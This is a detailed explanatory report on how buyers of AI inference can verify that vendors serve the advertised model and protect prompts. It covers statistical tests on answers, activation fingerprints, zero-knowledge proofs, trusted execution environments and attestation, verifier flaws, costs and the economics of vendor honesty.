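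Other simple tests did no better. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish quantised models from the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name fails because the vendor can add a hidden instruction to give a different one. Quantising Llama 3 70B barely changed its score on a general knowledge test, from 78.2% at full precision to 77.8%.

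A change this small might matter to a buyer only because they paid for the more expensive version. But the effect depends on the model and task. The same kind of quantisation cut the smallest Llama 3's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

A buyer who can run a genuine copy of the model locally can use a more sensitive test, which checks how highly that copy would have ranked the vendor's words. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reported that this approach detected substitutions better than earlier methods. The paper did not test it against a vendor that knew how the test worked and routed selected prompts to the genuine model.

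The cheapest recent test works because models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, each model has its own favourites. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five such questions 50 times each and compared the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. They tested every possible swap among 16 models, including current ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the four models whose testing costs they calculated, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per run. Collecting the stored answers cost at most another $0.96 per model.

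Miao and colleagues did not test quantised versions, so it isn't clear whether the method would detect them. An honest vendor can also fail the check if it has changed some settings. Large changes, such as giving the model a persona, made GPT-6 Sol fail every time, and some minor ones caused frequent failures in three of the four models. If a vendor fails, the buyer should first ask whether it adds its own instructions.

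A vendor can cheat on all these tests if it recognises the test prompts, by sending them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. The same five odd questions, sent 250 times in total, would be easy to recognise. A buyer could make the test harder to spot with prompts that resemble its normal work, but it would need more of them. The test prompts don't have to contain anything private, but the vendor can still read all the buyer's real prompts.

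### Fingerprints that a checker can recompute

To produce each token, a model calculates thousands of intermediate values, called activations, in each of its layers. These contain far more detail about the model than the output text does. If the vendor sends a small sample of them with its answer, someone with a copy of the same model can recalculate them and compare.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe a compact way to do this:

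1. While the model writes, the vendor's server picks out the 128 largest activations in the final layer, once every 32 tokens, and compresses them into 258 bytes.
2. The vendor sends these fingerprints to the checker.
3. The checker runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the finished answer, and compares the values.

Checking an answer is much faster than writing it because the model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once. Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison allows for some error. With the usual 16-bit numbers, a fingerprint fails if more than 38 of its 128 values differ in rough size. When the vendor and the checker ran the same model on different hardware and software, at most 28 values differed. At least 67 differed with a secretly altered prompt, and at least 125 with a different model.

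These results leave a wide margin, but Ong and colleagues found a much smaller one for 8-bit computation. The method also can't show how the vendor wrote the answer, because a cheaper model could write the text and the advertised model could then process it once to produce matching fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a vendor gains little this way because it still has to run the advertised model. But they note that processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing it, so the vendor would probably still save something.

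Their main method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by controlling the randomness. The vendor and checker use the same random seed, the number that determines all the model's random choices. Honest copies then choose the same token more than 98% of the time. When the vendor's token differs from the checker's, the checker measures how much lower the vendor's token scored. This detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and subtler changes within a few thousand. On one model, the differences between honest copies running on different types of GPU were large enough to hide the smallest changes, unless the checker used the same hardware as the vendor.

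Token-DiFR needs no extra data from the vendor, which only has to accept the seed. If the vendor doesn't, a buyer can remove the randomness by asking for the most likely token every time. Cai and colleagues had tried this and found that answers from different services never matched exactly. Token-DiFR doesn't need an exact match because it checks each token given the vendor's own preceding text, so an early difference doesn't invalidate the checks on later tokens. A buyer can use this method today to spot-check any vendor that serves an openly available model.

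These methods require someone to run the full model. A buyer can check a few answers by renting a GPU for a short time, but a buyer who could run the model for every prompt would have little need for the vendor. If the buyer hires someone else to check, that person also sees the prompts and answers. For a proprietary model, only the vendor or the developer has the weights, so an independent check isn't possible.

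### Random checks and the vendor's incentives

A buyer doesn't have to check every answer if the vendor can't predict which ones it will choose. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how developers trained a model using answers generated on strangers' computers. They used TOPLOC to check the answers up to 100 times faster than the contributors could generate them, rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work. The contributors didn't know which batches would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

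The same reasoning applies to a small vendor that cheats on one answer in ten. If the buyer checks 30 answers at random, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, assuming each check gives the right result. For the small vendor in the earlier example, raising the chance from 10% to 96% would increase its expected loss from $80,000 to $768,000, probably much more than a firm of that size could save on computing.

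This calculation assumes that other customers believe the accusation and leave. A fingerprint signed by the vendor would convince them more than a buyer's complaint that the answers seemed worse. Such checks therefore let a small vendor's reputation deter cheating where customers would otherwise not believe the accusation, but they don't replace that reputation.

### Checking without running the model

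*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to let the buyer check the model without a GPU. The vendor's server calculates a commitment to the activations, which is a short code that fixes their values without revealing them. The buyer then picks points in some of the layers, and the vendor has to reveal the values there and prove that they match the commitment. The vendor cannot change the values after seeing which points the buyer picked.

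For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the vendor's computing time, and the buyer's check took 0.12% of the time needed to run the model. The buyer sees only selected activations, so a vendor could cheat in the others. Baser and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the layers that most affect the output, but acknowledge that the guarantee is statistical. Their scheme also needs a trusted party to set it up and publish a commitment to the right model.

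A similar proposal, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), has the vendor reveal the values along a path through the network. Committing to a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof of the same model took 388 seconds. The method is faster because it relies on an assumption about how different models' activations vary, as well as on cryptography. The buyer must download about 3.4 megabytes for each check, including some of the model's weights.

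### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof gives a stronger guarantee and doesn't require the buyer to have the model. The vendor first publishes the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers, and a commitment to the weights. With an answer, it can then send a proof of this statement:

There are weights that match the commitment and that, in this architecture, produce this answer from this prompt.

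To make the proof, the vendor's software turns the model's whole calculation into equations and shows that they all hold. The buyer can check the proof in seconds without a GPU. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond that, so a vendor can keep them secret.

The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A single proof can cover a whole text, and *Sable* (2026), which compares systems on that basis, reports that zkLLM took about 30 seconds per billion parameters to prove 1,000 tokens. Ong and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take weeks, but they assumed a separate proof for every token.

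The best systems had become far faster by November 2026. *Sable* took 0.48 to 0.75 seconds by the same measure on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so proving a 1,000-token exchange would take about 15 to 24 seconds. Part of the improvement came from a faster GPU. *Sable* does not yet hide the weights, but this hardly matters to a vendor whose model anyone can download. FlashProve, which does hide them, took 0.56 seconds for each billion parameters in use, on one H100 with fairly short texts. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system aimed at commercial AI services.

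These are the fastest results, and a vendor with ordinary equipment might be much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, took 104 seconds on a processor without a GPU, and that the largest version tested took 526 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that proving takes 24 to about 1,000 times as long as running the model, in cases where the developers reported both times. A vendor that proved every answer would have to charge many times its usual price.

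Proving a few answers is more realistic, because the vendor can reply immediately and prove an answer later if the buyer asks. The vendor can also prove only some of the model's layers, as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did in a single run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* called these systems early-stage infrastructure in June 2026. That still seems right for everyday use, although *Sable* would already be fast enough for occasional audits.

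### What a proof leaves open when the weights are secret

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a vendor can produce a valid proof for a 70-billion-parameter model without doing a 70-billion-parameter model's work. The proof establishes that some set of secret weights fits the declared architecture and produces the answer, but not that those weights make good use of the architecture. A dishonest vendor could declare a large model whose weights make it equivalent to a much smaller one, answer at the smaller model's running cost, and still produce valid proofs.

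In this case, the cryptography works as designed and the answer does follow from the committed weights, but the proof is not evidence of size or effort. Gong and colleagues found explanations that mistakenly treat it as such, published by Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, and CoinGecko, a market-data company.

The finding does not apply to models with public weights. If a vendor claims to serve a particular Qwen model, the buyer or an auditor can calculate the commitment from the published files and compare it with the vendor's. Many small vendors serve openly available models, so their buyers can avoid the problem this way. A vendor that sells its own secret model has no published files to compare against, so its buyers would have to judge the model by the quality of its answers, which they should probably do anyway.

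### Hardware that identifies the model

A TEE can settle the question without either side running the model a second time, if its attestation report covers a hash of the model's weights. The buyer can compare that hash with the hash of the developer's published files. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an H100 with a small Llama model. The TEE reduced tokens per second by 15% for a single request, but by only 3% when 64 requests ran at once, which is closer to how a busy service operates.

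Unlike the other methods, this one can keep prompts private. But vendors don't always include the weights, as Bednar found with the GPU machine behind Venice. A vendor that owns its server might also use a published hardware attack to forge the report. A forged report would not make a small model answer like a large one, so a cheap test of the answers is a useful second check that doesn't depend on the chip maker.

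Attesting the GPU requires a recent and expensive model. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, present a hybrid called VeriAttn, in which a TEE on an Intel processor checks the work of an ordinary GPU. It builds on an old shortcut for checking matrix multiplication. Suppose the GPU reports that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The TEE picks a random vector r and checks whether

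A(Br) = Cr

This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. A wrong answer might pass one check by luck but is very unlikely to pass several with different vectors.

Earlier hybrids ran the multiplications on the GPU but kept the other steps inside the TEE, which meant moving large amounts of data between the two. VeriAttn also runs the rest of the attention calculation, in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, on the GPU and checks the result. It processed 6,000-token prompts about three times as fast as an earlier hybrid and generated long answers about four to five times as fast. zkLLM was roughly a hundred times slower than VeriAttn.

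Chen and colleagues aimed to protect the correctness of the answer and treated privacy as a separate problem. The GPU sits outside the TEE, so whoever controls the server may be able to read what it processes. VeriAttn could help a vendor with older GPUs support claim 3, but the vendor's buyers would get none of the privacy that makes a TEE attractive.

### Why a correct answer doesn't protect the prompt

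Statistical tests, fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs all examine the relationship between a prompt, a model and an answer. They cannot detect whether the vendor keeps a copy of the prompt, because copying it does not change the prompt, model, answer, activations or proof. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the vendor's weights from the buyer, but the vendor has to read the prompt to produce the proof.

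Claim 3 is easier to enforce than claims 1 and 2 because the buyer can test the answers for evidence of the wrong model. Of the methods here, only a TEE that covers both the processor and the GPU can restrict what happens to the prompt.

| Method | 1. Nobody reads the data | 2. No retention or training | 3. The right model answers | 4. The software is sound | 5. The vendor stays in business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
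| Statistical tests on answers | No | No | Catches most swaps, but often misses mild quantisation and fails if the vendor recognises the test | May reveal faults that change the answers | No |
| Fingerprints or shared random seeds | No | No | Strong evidence for the answers checked, if the checker has a trusted reference for the model | May reveal faults in how the model runs | No |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | No | Yes for the answers proved, if the weights are public | Covers only the model's calculation | No |
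| Processor TEE checking an ordinary GPU | No | No | Yes, if the TEE checks the weights and the hardware is secure | Identifies the checking software | No |
| TEE covering processor and GPU, with measured weights | Yes, if the hardware and software are secure | Yes, if the measured software doesn't keep or export data | Yes, if the hardware and software are secure | Identifies the version, but not its flaws | No |

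## Who checks an attestation, and how hard it is

Even a TEE that covers the processor, the GPU and the model's weights protects a buyer only if someone checks its evidence and acts on the result. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security chips, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results where nobody looks.

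Checking by hand is laborious. For its AI service, Phala lists the usual checks of the nonce, signature, measurements and key before the buyer sends a prompt. After the answer arrives, the buyer also has to verify a signed receipt, compare it with the exact data sent and received, and examine the evidence for the machine behind the gateway. Phala warns that downloading and reading the evidence verifies nothing. Almost every buyer will therefore leave the work to software or to someone else.

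### Five ways to have the evidence checked

| Who or what checks | Whom the buyer trusts, besides the chip maker | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| A script in a web page | Whoever runs the website | The page should refuse to send the prompt, but the website can change the page at any time |
| The vendor's own software | The vendor, unless someone else has reviewed the software | The software should refuse to connect |
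| An independent program on the buyer's computer | The program's author | The program should refuse to send the prompt |
| A chip maker's or cloud company's verification service | The company running the service | The service withholds its approval, and the buyer's software decides what to do |
| An auditor | The auditor | The auditor reports the problem, but prompts keep flowing unless the buyer's software accepts only audited versions |

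A web page is easiest for the buyer, who installs nothing. Tinfoil's chat page checks the evidence in the browser, according to Tanya, but Tinfoil also serves the page. A browser normally fetches a page's code from the website, so a dishonest vendor could send one customer a version that displays a successful check without running one, and other customers would see nothing unusual. Bednar mentions a website, getbased.health, that runs the check in the visitor's browser using an independent library. If a different company runs the website, the AI vendor can't tamper with the page, but the visitor has to trust that company instead.

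Software that the buyer installs is harder to change secretly, because the buyer has a copy to compare with other customers' copies. Cohere's proxy comes as a standalone program or a Python package. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* explains that customers can't reach an encrypted model without the proxy, so nobody can skip the check by accident.

A vendor's software may still check less than the buyer assumes. Phala's library verifies Intel's signature, but Phala acknowledges that the library doesn't check whether the machine runs the production or the development version of dstack's operating system. A buyer who relied only on the library would not detect the development versions that Miller and Bednar found on Phala's machines.

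A buyer who uses an independent program doesn't have to rely on the vendor to report its own faults. Bednar's proxy runs on the buyer's computer, and most AI tools can use it like an ordinary OpenAI-style service. But independence doesn't guarantee quality. The proxy builds on a library by elkimek, which *venice-e2ee* describes as "Vibecoded", a term that usually means an AI wrote the code with little human review. The library uses audited code for encryption, which helps but would not protect a prompt if the surrounding code accepted the wrong key.

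A verification service interprets hardware signatures and patch levels for the buyer, but it may not check the software. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post by deeglaze, an engineer then working on confidential computing at Google, compared three services. Intel's service confirmed that a report was genuine and that the host's TDX firmware was in an acceptable state, but it didn't check the software measurements. Microsoft's service repeated the measurements for the customer to check. Google's service went further, but only for a product in which Google supplied most of the software. The services may have added checks since then. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attestation in the major public clouds, found that customers often have to trust different parties from the ones they might expect.

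Some services depend on others. Intel's can cover the GPU by forwarding the evidence to Nvidia's service. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no approval, even for a sound machine. Depending on their software, the buyer then either has to wait for approval or goes ahead without protection.

An auditor can judge whether the approved software handles prompts properly, which the automatic checks cannot. No customer will read all the code in a modern server, so, as deeglaze points out, customers ultimately have to trust the people who produced it. An audit gives them a second opinion. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that all of a cloud's customers rely on a single vetted audit, which would spread the cost.

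### Faults in the verifiers and instructions

As of May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* reported that Phala's verifier read signed tokens from Intel's and Nvidia's verification services without checking the signatures. Anyone can write the text of a token, so an unchecked one proves nothing by itself. This flaw is more serious if the vendor delivers the token, because the vendor could forge it. If the verifier fetches the token directly from Intel over a secure connection, a forger would have to break into that connection.

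The flaw also affects people who don't install the verifier themselves, because Miller's registry uses the verifier and Phala cites it as the basis for RedPill's assurances to users. Phala doesn't appear to have announced a fix.

The verifier's results are also easy to misread. Phala's *private-ai-verifier* gives sample results for models from Tinfoil, RedPill and NEAR AI, all marked "model_verified: true". The samples include details such as the type of hardware, but no hash of the model's weights, so they don't show which model answers. The RedPill sample is for gpt-oss-20b. In May, Miller's registry reported the operator login on that model's machine.

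Venice's problem was in its instructions for AI agents that write connection software. According to Miller's registry, the instructions gave the wrong name for the encryption protocol, linked to a missing page and described none of the standard checks. An agent that followed them would accept the first key the server offered, so it might encrypt the prompt to an impostor's key.

Venice's main developer guide was better by June. In it, Venice told developers to check the nonce and confirm that debugging was off and the attestation was valid. The guide's outline doesn't mention comparing the measurement with a reviewed version, unless "attestation validity" includes that. It is unclear whether Venice has also corrected its instructions for agents.

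When AI agents fail on Venice's encrypted route, the cause is tool calls, the structured instructions they send to other software. Venice's interface can't encrypt these, so Bednar's software has to infer them from the model's ordinary text, which is unreliable. A package for the Rust programming language, *venice-e2ee-proxy*, is meant to do this more systematically. It instructs the model to write tool calls in a fixed format, then checks each one against the list of available tools. Its documentation warns that this isn't the same as native support, which Venice doesn't appear to have added.

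Phala promised in its November documentation that its own service won't forward a prompt to any model if the next machine fails its check. It is unclear whether this rule now covers prompts that arrive through Venice. When Bednar examined Phala's gateway, it forwarded those prompts even if the check failed.

### Software that nobody outside can rebuild

Even a faultless verifier needs a reference value that someone can trace to readable source code. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 projects that use TEEs. Only 27 had published both their source code and a measurement or finished program to compare it with. The researchers tried to rebuild those 27 and got matching measurements for ten, three of them only after the developers supplied missing information. For the other 91% of projects, an outsider could not confirm that the program matched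 published code.

Most of the projects used SGX, Intel's older technology, and few were AI services, so the figure may not apply to today's vendors. Four of the 15 projects on AMD's SEV-SNP succeeded, but the difference between technologies was not statistically significant. Build tools mattered more. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for reproducible builds succeeded, compared with about 5% of those with no identifiable build system.

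Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers. Only one said reproducibility was a priority. Before the researchers explained the term, only three described it as getting the same program from the same source code, and seven thought of repeating published results. Yet the work can be manageable. At one project, it took a full-time employee five to six weeks.

Readable code may also be insecure. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (2025) studied 241 open-source projects using SGX or Arm's TrustZone, a TEE common in phones. About a quarter had insecure practices, such as writing secrets into the code or leaking them through logs. Attestation would correctly identify such a program, and a buyer's software would accept it if its measurement were on the approved list.

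### What people understand about TEEs

McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, surveyed 966 American adults in two rounds. About 7% were already familiar with TEEs. In the first round, participants read one of 12 short explanations and imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart-home device that would store their data in a TEE. They then answered ten true-or-false questions.

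Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a TEE's features correctly, but only 71.5% of those about its limits. Guessing would get 50% right, so if everyone who didn't know an answer guessed, participants knew about 73% of the answers about features and 43% of those about limits. The best explanations avoided technical language and named a specific threat that a TEE prevents. In the second round, McCall and colleagues added answers to common questions. These helped people with some questions about features but made them more likely to get some questions about limits wrong.

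Learning about TEEs made people more confident in them. Of those who received some information, 80.3% said the TEE made them feel their data was at least somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of those who received none. But the explanations barely changed their willingness to use the product. Many worried about things a TEE doesn't address, such as what data the researchers would collect and whether people with legitimate access would share it. If a small AI vendor advertises its TEE, customers may still ask mostly about the vendor.

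Apple's users need to understand very little because their devices do the checking. Before a device releases the key to a request, it checks the server's attestation and confirms that the server's software appears in the public log, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes. Apple tells users that independent researchers can verify its privacy promise at any time, and some have tried. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) tested the service and found that its answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple keeping nothing, but a service could also store requests without letting them affect later answers.

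No published study appears to have tested how well Apple's customers understand Private Cloud Compute. Apple devices can produce a report of the requests they send to the service, and the nearest evidence is a poll about these reports by the Apple news site 9to5Mac. Only 15% of respondents found anything in theirs, according to heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare*. The poll doesn't show whether anyone could have interpreted a full report.

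### The browser padlock

For decades, browsers displayed a padlock when a connection was encrypted. The padlock was a simpler signal than attestation, and people had far longer to learn it. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google asked 1,880 American Chrome users what it meant (*It builds trust with the customers*). Only 11% chose connection security alone. Another 59% expected connection security along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections. About half of respondents thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

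The researchers also showed each person a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. When the address bar had a padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when it didn't. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The purchase was imaginary, and the survey may have made people look harder than usual, but the differences are large.

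When Google announced that Chrome would drop the padlock, it cited the 11% figure and noted that most phishing sites also used encrypted connections, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. A later British study, reported by RTÉ, found that 63% of people thought they knew what the padlock meant, but only 7% actually knew.

A badge for attested AI would probably work no better than the padlock. Customers could take it as a sign that the vendor is honest or financially sound, though attestation establishes neither. If the badge attracted buyers, as the padlock did, vendors would have a reason to display it even when the evidence behind it was weak. It would then resemble the privacy seals that Edelman studied. Software that silently blocks unsafe connections, as Apple's does, avoids the problem because customers have nothing to interpret.

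### What corporate buyers accept

Corporate buyers have security staff who could learn what an attestation report means, but it is less clear that they want to. The only developer in Wilde's interviews who treated reproducibility as a priority also sold it as a feature. The developer said customers thought it was important until they learned what verification involved, and then decided that "It's enough if you can like have a checkbox".

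Microsoft had a similar experience with more technical customers. According to deeglaze, the company tried letting Azure customers supply their own firmware, so that they could check a measurement they had made themselves, but too few wanted to maintain the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group says customers now expect continuous proof that their machines are genuine, but it promotes attestation standards and offers no figures.

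No company appears to have said publicly that it accepts attestation in place of a SOC 2 report. Vendors seem to expect buyers to want both. Tinfoil completed a SOC 2 audit although its whole business is verification, and Intel advertises an ISO 27001 certificate for Trust Authority, its service for verifying other companies' machines. Wanting both is sensible because they overlap very little. Attestation identifies the software currently receiving a buyer's prompts, and an auditor can examine things that no attestation report covers, such as how the vendor handles departing employees.

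For now, a small vendor should probably treat attestation as an addition to its SOC 2 report. It may help most when a buyer's security team has a specific objection, such as that the vendor's staff can read prompts. Even then, someone on that team has to know what the evidence proves.

### Can a few experts check for everyone?

Wilde and colleagues argue that ordinary users don't have to check the software themselves. A few skilled people can read the code, rebuild it and publish the measurement, and everyone else's software can check attestations against it. This is the only realistic way for most buyers to benefit from attestation, but it works only if the vendor serves every buyer the same logged software. Otherwise, the experts could approve the public version while the vendor runs a different one for a buyer it wants to spy on.

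A transparency log helps enforce this condition if the buyer's software rejects anything missing from the log. That software must also be the same as everyone else's. A vendor that runs the check in a web page could give one buyer a malicious page without changing its servers.

Identical software may still not be enough, because the host chooses which machine handles each request. As deeglaze notes, a host that has extracted one machine's secrets can send a chosen target's requests there. The experts would still find the same approved software on every machine. Apple requires Private Cloud Compute to have "non-targetability", meaning that an attacker should not be able to single out a particular user, so it hides users' identities from its servers. But a small vendor that bills companies through named accounts will often know whose prompt it is handling.

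A log doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the software. Suppose each customer independently has a 2% chance of examining it. If a vendor has 1,000 customers, at least one is almost certain to look. With 20 customers, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A small vendor's customers therefore get less protection from one another than a large vendor's do, even if both vendors publish the same evidence. A small vendor can improve the odds by paying for a review, or by using components that other vendors' customers also examine.

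## What attestation costs a small vendor and what it is worth

An audit as thorough as WhatsApp's could cost a small vendor more than a year's profit. The vendor can postpone the audit, but it has to pay for slower hardware and harder maintenance from the first day.

### How much slower the model runs

Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations inside a GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran a large matrix multiplication in this mode on Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, and it reached 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from the encrypted traffic between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine.

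The processor sends the GPU many small commands for each token. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that sending one command on a B300 took 26 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 7.4 outside it. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and telling the GPU to replay it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested both methods with a simplified model on a B200, another Blackwell chip. Confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent about 181 commands separately, but only 4% longer when the GPU replayed a recording.

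Studies of the H100 found modest slowdowns. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in tokens per second. The loss shrank with longer prompts and more simultaneous requests, a pattern that *EnclaveX* (2026) also found on the newer H200. The prototype in *OpenPcc* had a median loss of 3.78%, and its first token arrived 6.73% later. Obtaining the attestation took about two seconds, but a client can reuse the result for several minutes. Spread over 100 requests, the attestation adds about 22 milliseconds to each.

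Chrapek and colleagues, whose work Intel partly funded, also ran models on Intel processors without a GPU. The TEE reduced output by less than 10% when the model fit in one processor's memory. For a small model answering few requests at a time, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel processor. A new vendor with a small model and few customers may therefore not need a GPU at first.

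Results for Blackwell chips vary much more. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a B300 with tuned software lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its output. The results average about 96% of normal performance, not the 98% advertised in the subtitle. Asad and Grunseid found losses of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% on a busy B300 but only about 1% on a lightly loaded one. Verma and Drean found that the delay between tokens grew by about 1% with tuned software and more than doubled when untuned software handled only a few requests at once.

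Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Verma and Drean founded Tinfoil. Both companies sell confidential computing, so neither pair had much reason to publish discouraging figures, which makes their higher figures more believable. But the four sets of results don't really conflict, because most of the difference comes from software. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing a single setting recovered 57% of the lost speed.

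Small vendors that offer many models on few GPUs have a further problem, because each switch between models sends a whole model through the encrypted connection. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that an H100 switching models this way produced 45–70% more output with confidential mode off. Better software can help here too. Yin and Wang wrote a program that cut the loading time for one large model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

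Suppose a vendor spends $500,000 a year on GPUs and wants to serve the same number of customers after switching to confidential mode. If confidential mode cuts its output by 3%, it needs about $15,000 more hardware a year. If the cut is 27%, it needs $185,000 more, which is nearly all of the $200,000 profit in the earlier example.

### Maintenance without looking inside

Engineers usually investigate a fault by logging in to the server and reading its logs, but a service that keeps out its own staff can't allow this. The image for *OpenPcc* has no remote login, command line or privileged account. Nvidia also disables detailed profiling of the GPU in confidential mode, because the profiler could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual GPU timers became unreliable and could report negative durations.

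If a customer complains about a bad answer, the vendor can't look up the prompt. The customer has to send it again or describe the problem. The vendor also can't search old conversations for signs of misuse, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping them.

When Tinfoil launched, its founders blamed this kind of difficulty, particularly monitoring and managing secret keys, for the slow adoption of confidential computing. If the extra work takes half the time of an engineer who costs $160,000 a year, it adds $80,000 a year to the vendor's costs, far more than the slowdown costs on well-tuned hardware. A large company would spread the same expense over many more customers.

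### What buyers pay

Buyers may not see these costs in the price. Kerner reported that Cohere added encryption to Model Vault at no extra charge, though the company promised this only "as of today". Each customer has its own servers, so if encryption slows them down, the customer gets less output for the same fee.

For openly available models, a buyer can compare attested and ordinary hosting directly. These were prices in late 2026, in dollars per million tokens of input and output:

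| Model | Attested hosting | Ordinary hosting |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | Phala: $1.40 / $4.40 | OpenRouter and Doubleword: $1.40 / $4.40 |
| Kimi K3 | Phala: $3.00 / $15.00; Chutes: $1.85 / $9.50 | Doubleword: $3.00 / $15.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Phala and Chutes: $0.44 / $1.32 | Doubleword: $0.09 / $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Phala: $0.30 / $1.20 | DeepSeek: $0.15 / $0.60, doubling at peak hours |

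The attested prices come from Phala's *Pricing* and Chutes' *Pricing*. The ordinary prices for the first two models come from OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3*, Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* and Doubleword's *Kimi K3*.

Attestation added nothing to the price of GLM 5.3, and Chutes charged less for Kimi K3 with attestation than Doubleword did without it. But attested hosting of the older DeepSeek model cost five to seven times Doubleword's price. Doubleword mainly sells batch processing and has limited capacity for immediate answers, so its price may be unusually low. It also halves its price for GLM 5.3 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours, while Phala and Chutes list no such discount.

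These prices are weak evidence of what attestation costs to provide. Phala's price for the older DeepSeek model matches DeepSeek's former peak rate, and its price for V4.1 Flash matches DeepSeek's new peak rate, as listed in deepakness's *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. Phala may be copying the developer's price list. Attested vendors also charge different prices for the same model. For Kimi K2.6, Phala charged $1.09 and $4.60, while Chutes charged $0.39 and $1.80. Some of them may be selling at a loss to win customers, as honest newcomers do in Shapiro's model.

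### Buying the hardware instead

A buyer could avoid having to trust a vendor by running the model in its own office. Bednar estimated the cost using two of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, which together can run a model with more than 200 billion parameters. The pair costs about $10,000 and might be out of date in two years, which works out to $417 a month over that time. Electricity adds $40 to $60, for a monthly total of roughly $460 to $480.

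Bednar calculated that this becomes cheaper than paying a vendor only when a buyer processes more than half a billion tokens a month. At Phala's price for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with four input tokens for every output token, the threshold is close to a billion. The machines would also be poor at handling many requests at once, so a buyer with enough work to justify them might find them too slow.

The estimate leaves out the time spent maintaining the machines, but $480 a month is still not much for a law firm with a few very sensitive cases. The firm would not have to worry about a vendor reading, keeping or training on its documents, and it would know which model it was running.

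A small vendor can also rent an attested GPU. Chutes charges $2.25 an hour for a confidential RTX Pro 6000, or about $1,640 for a month of continuous use, plus a small set-up fee. Phala's prices start at $4.40 an hour, or about $3,200 a month. Hourly rental suits occasional work, but the buyer still has to check the host's evidence.

### When attestation makes honesty pay

In the earlier example, a small vendor with a 10% chance of being caught had $80,000 at stake, less than the $100,000 it could get for its customers' data.

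Meta's prices give some idea of what such data is worth. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reported that Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for its Muse Spark 1.3 model if the customer's data stays private, but $0.10 and $0.20 if Meta can train on it. At that discount, 18 billion tokens would be worth between $21,000 and $73,000, depending on how many were output. The discount may overstate the data's value if Meta is also using it to attract customers, but a single trade secret could be worth far more than its length suggests. Still, $100,000 is a plausible figure for a small vendor.

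Now suppose the vendor rents confidential virtual machines from an independent cloud company. Attestation keeps the vendor from accessing the prompts, but the vendor can still misuse $30,000 worth of data outside the TEE, such as account records and support emails. Since it has $80,000 at stake, it is better off staying honest.

If the vendor owns the server and can defeat the TEE for $1,000, it can take all the data and gain $99,000. Cheating is still more profitable than honesty, so attestation has barely changed the vendor's incentives.

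| Situation | Gain from cheating | Does honesty pay at a 10% chance of being caught? | Chance needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attestation | $100,000 | No | 12.5% |
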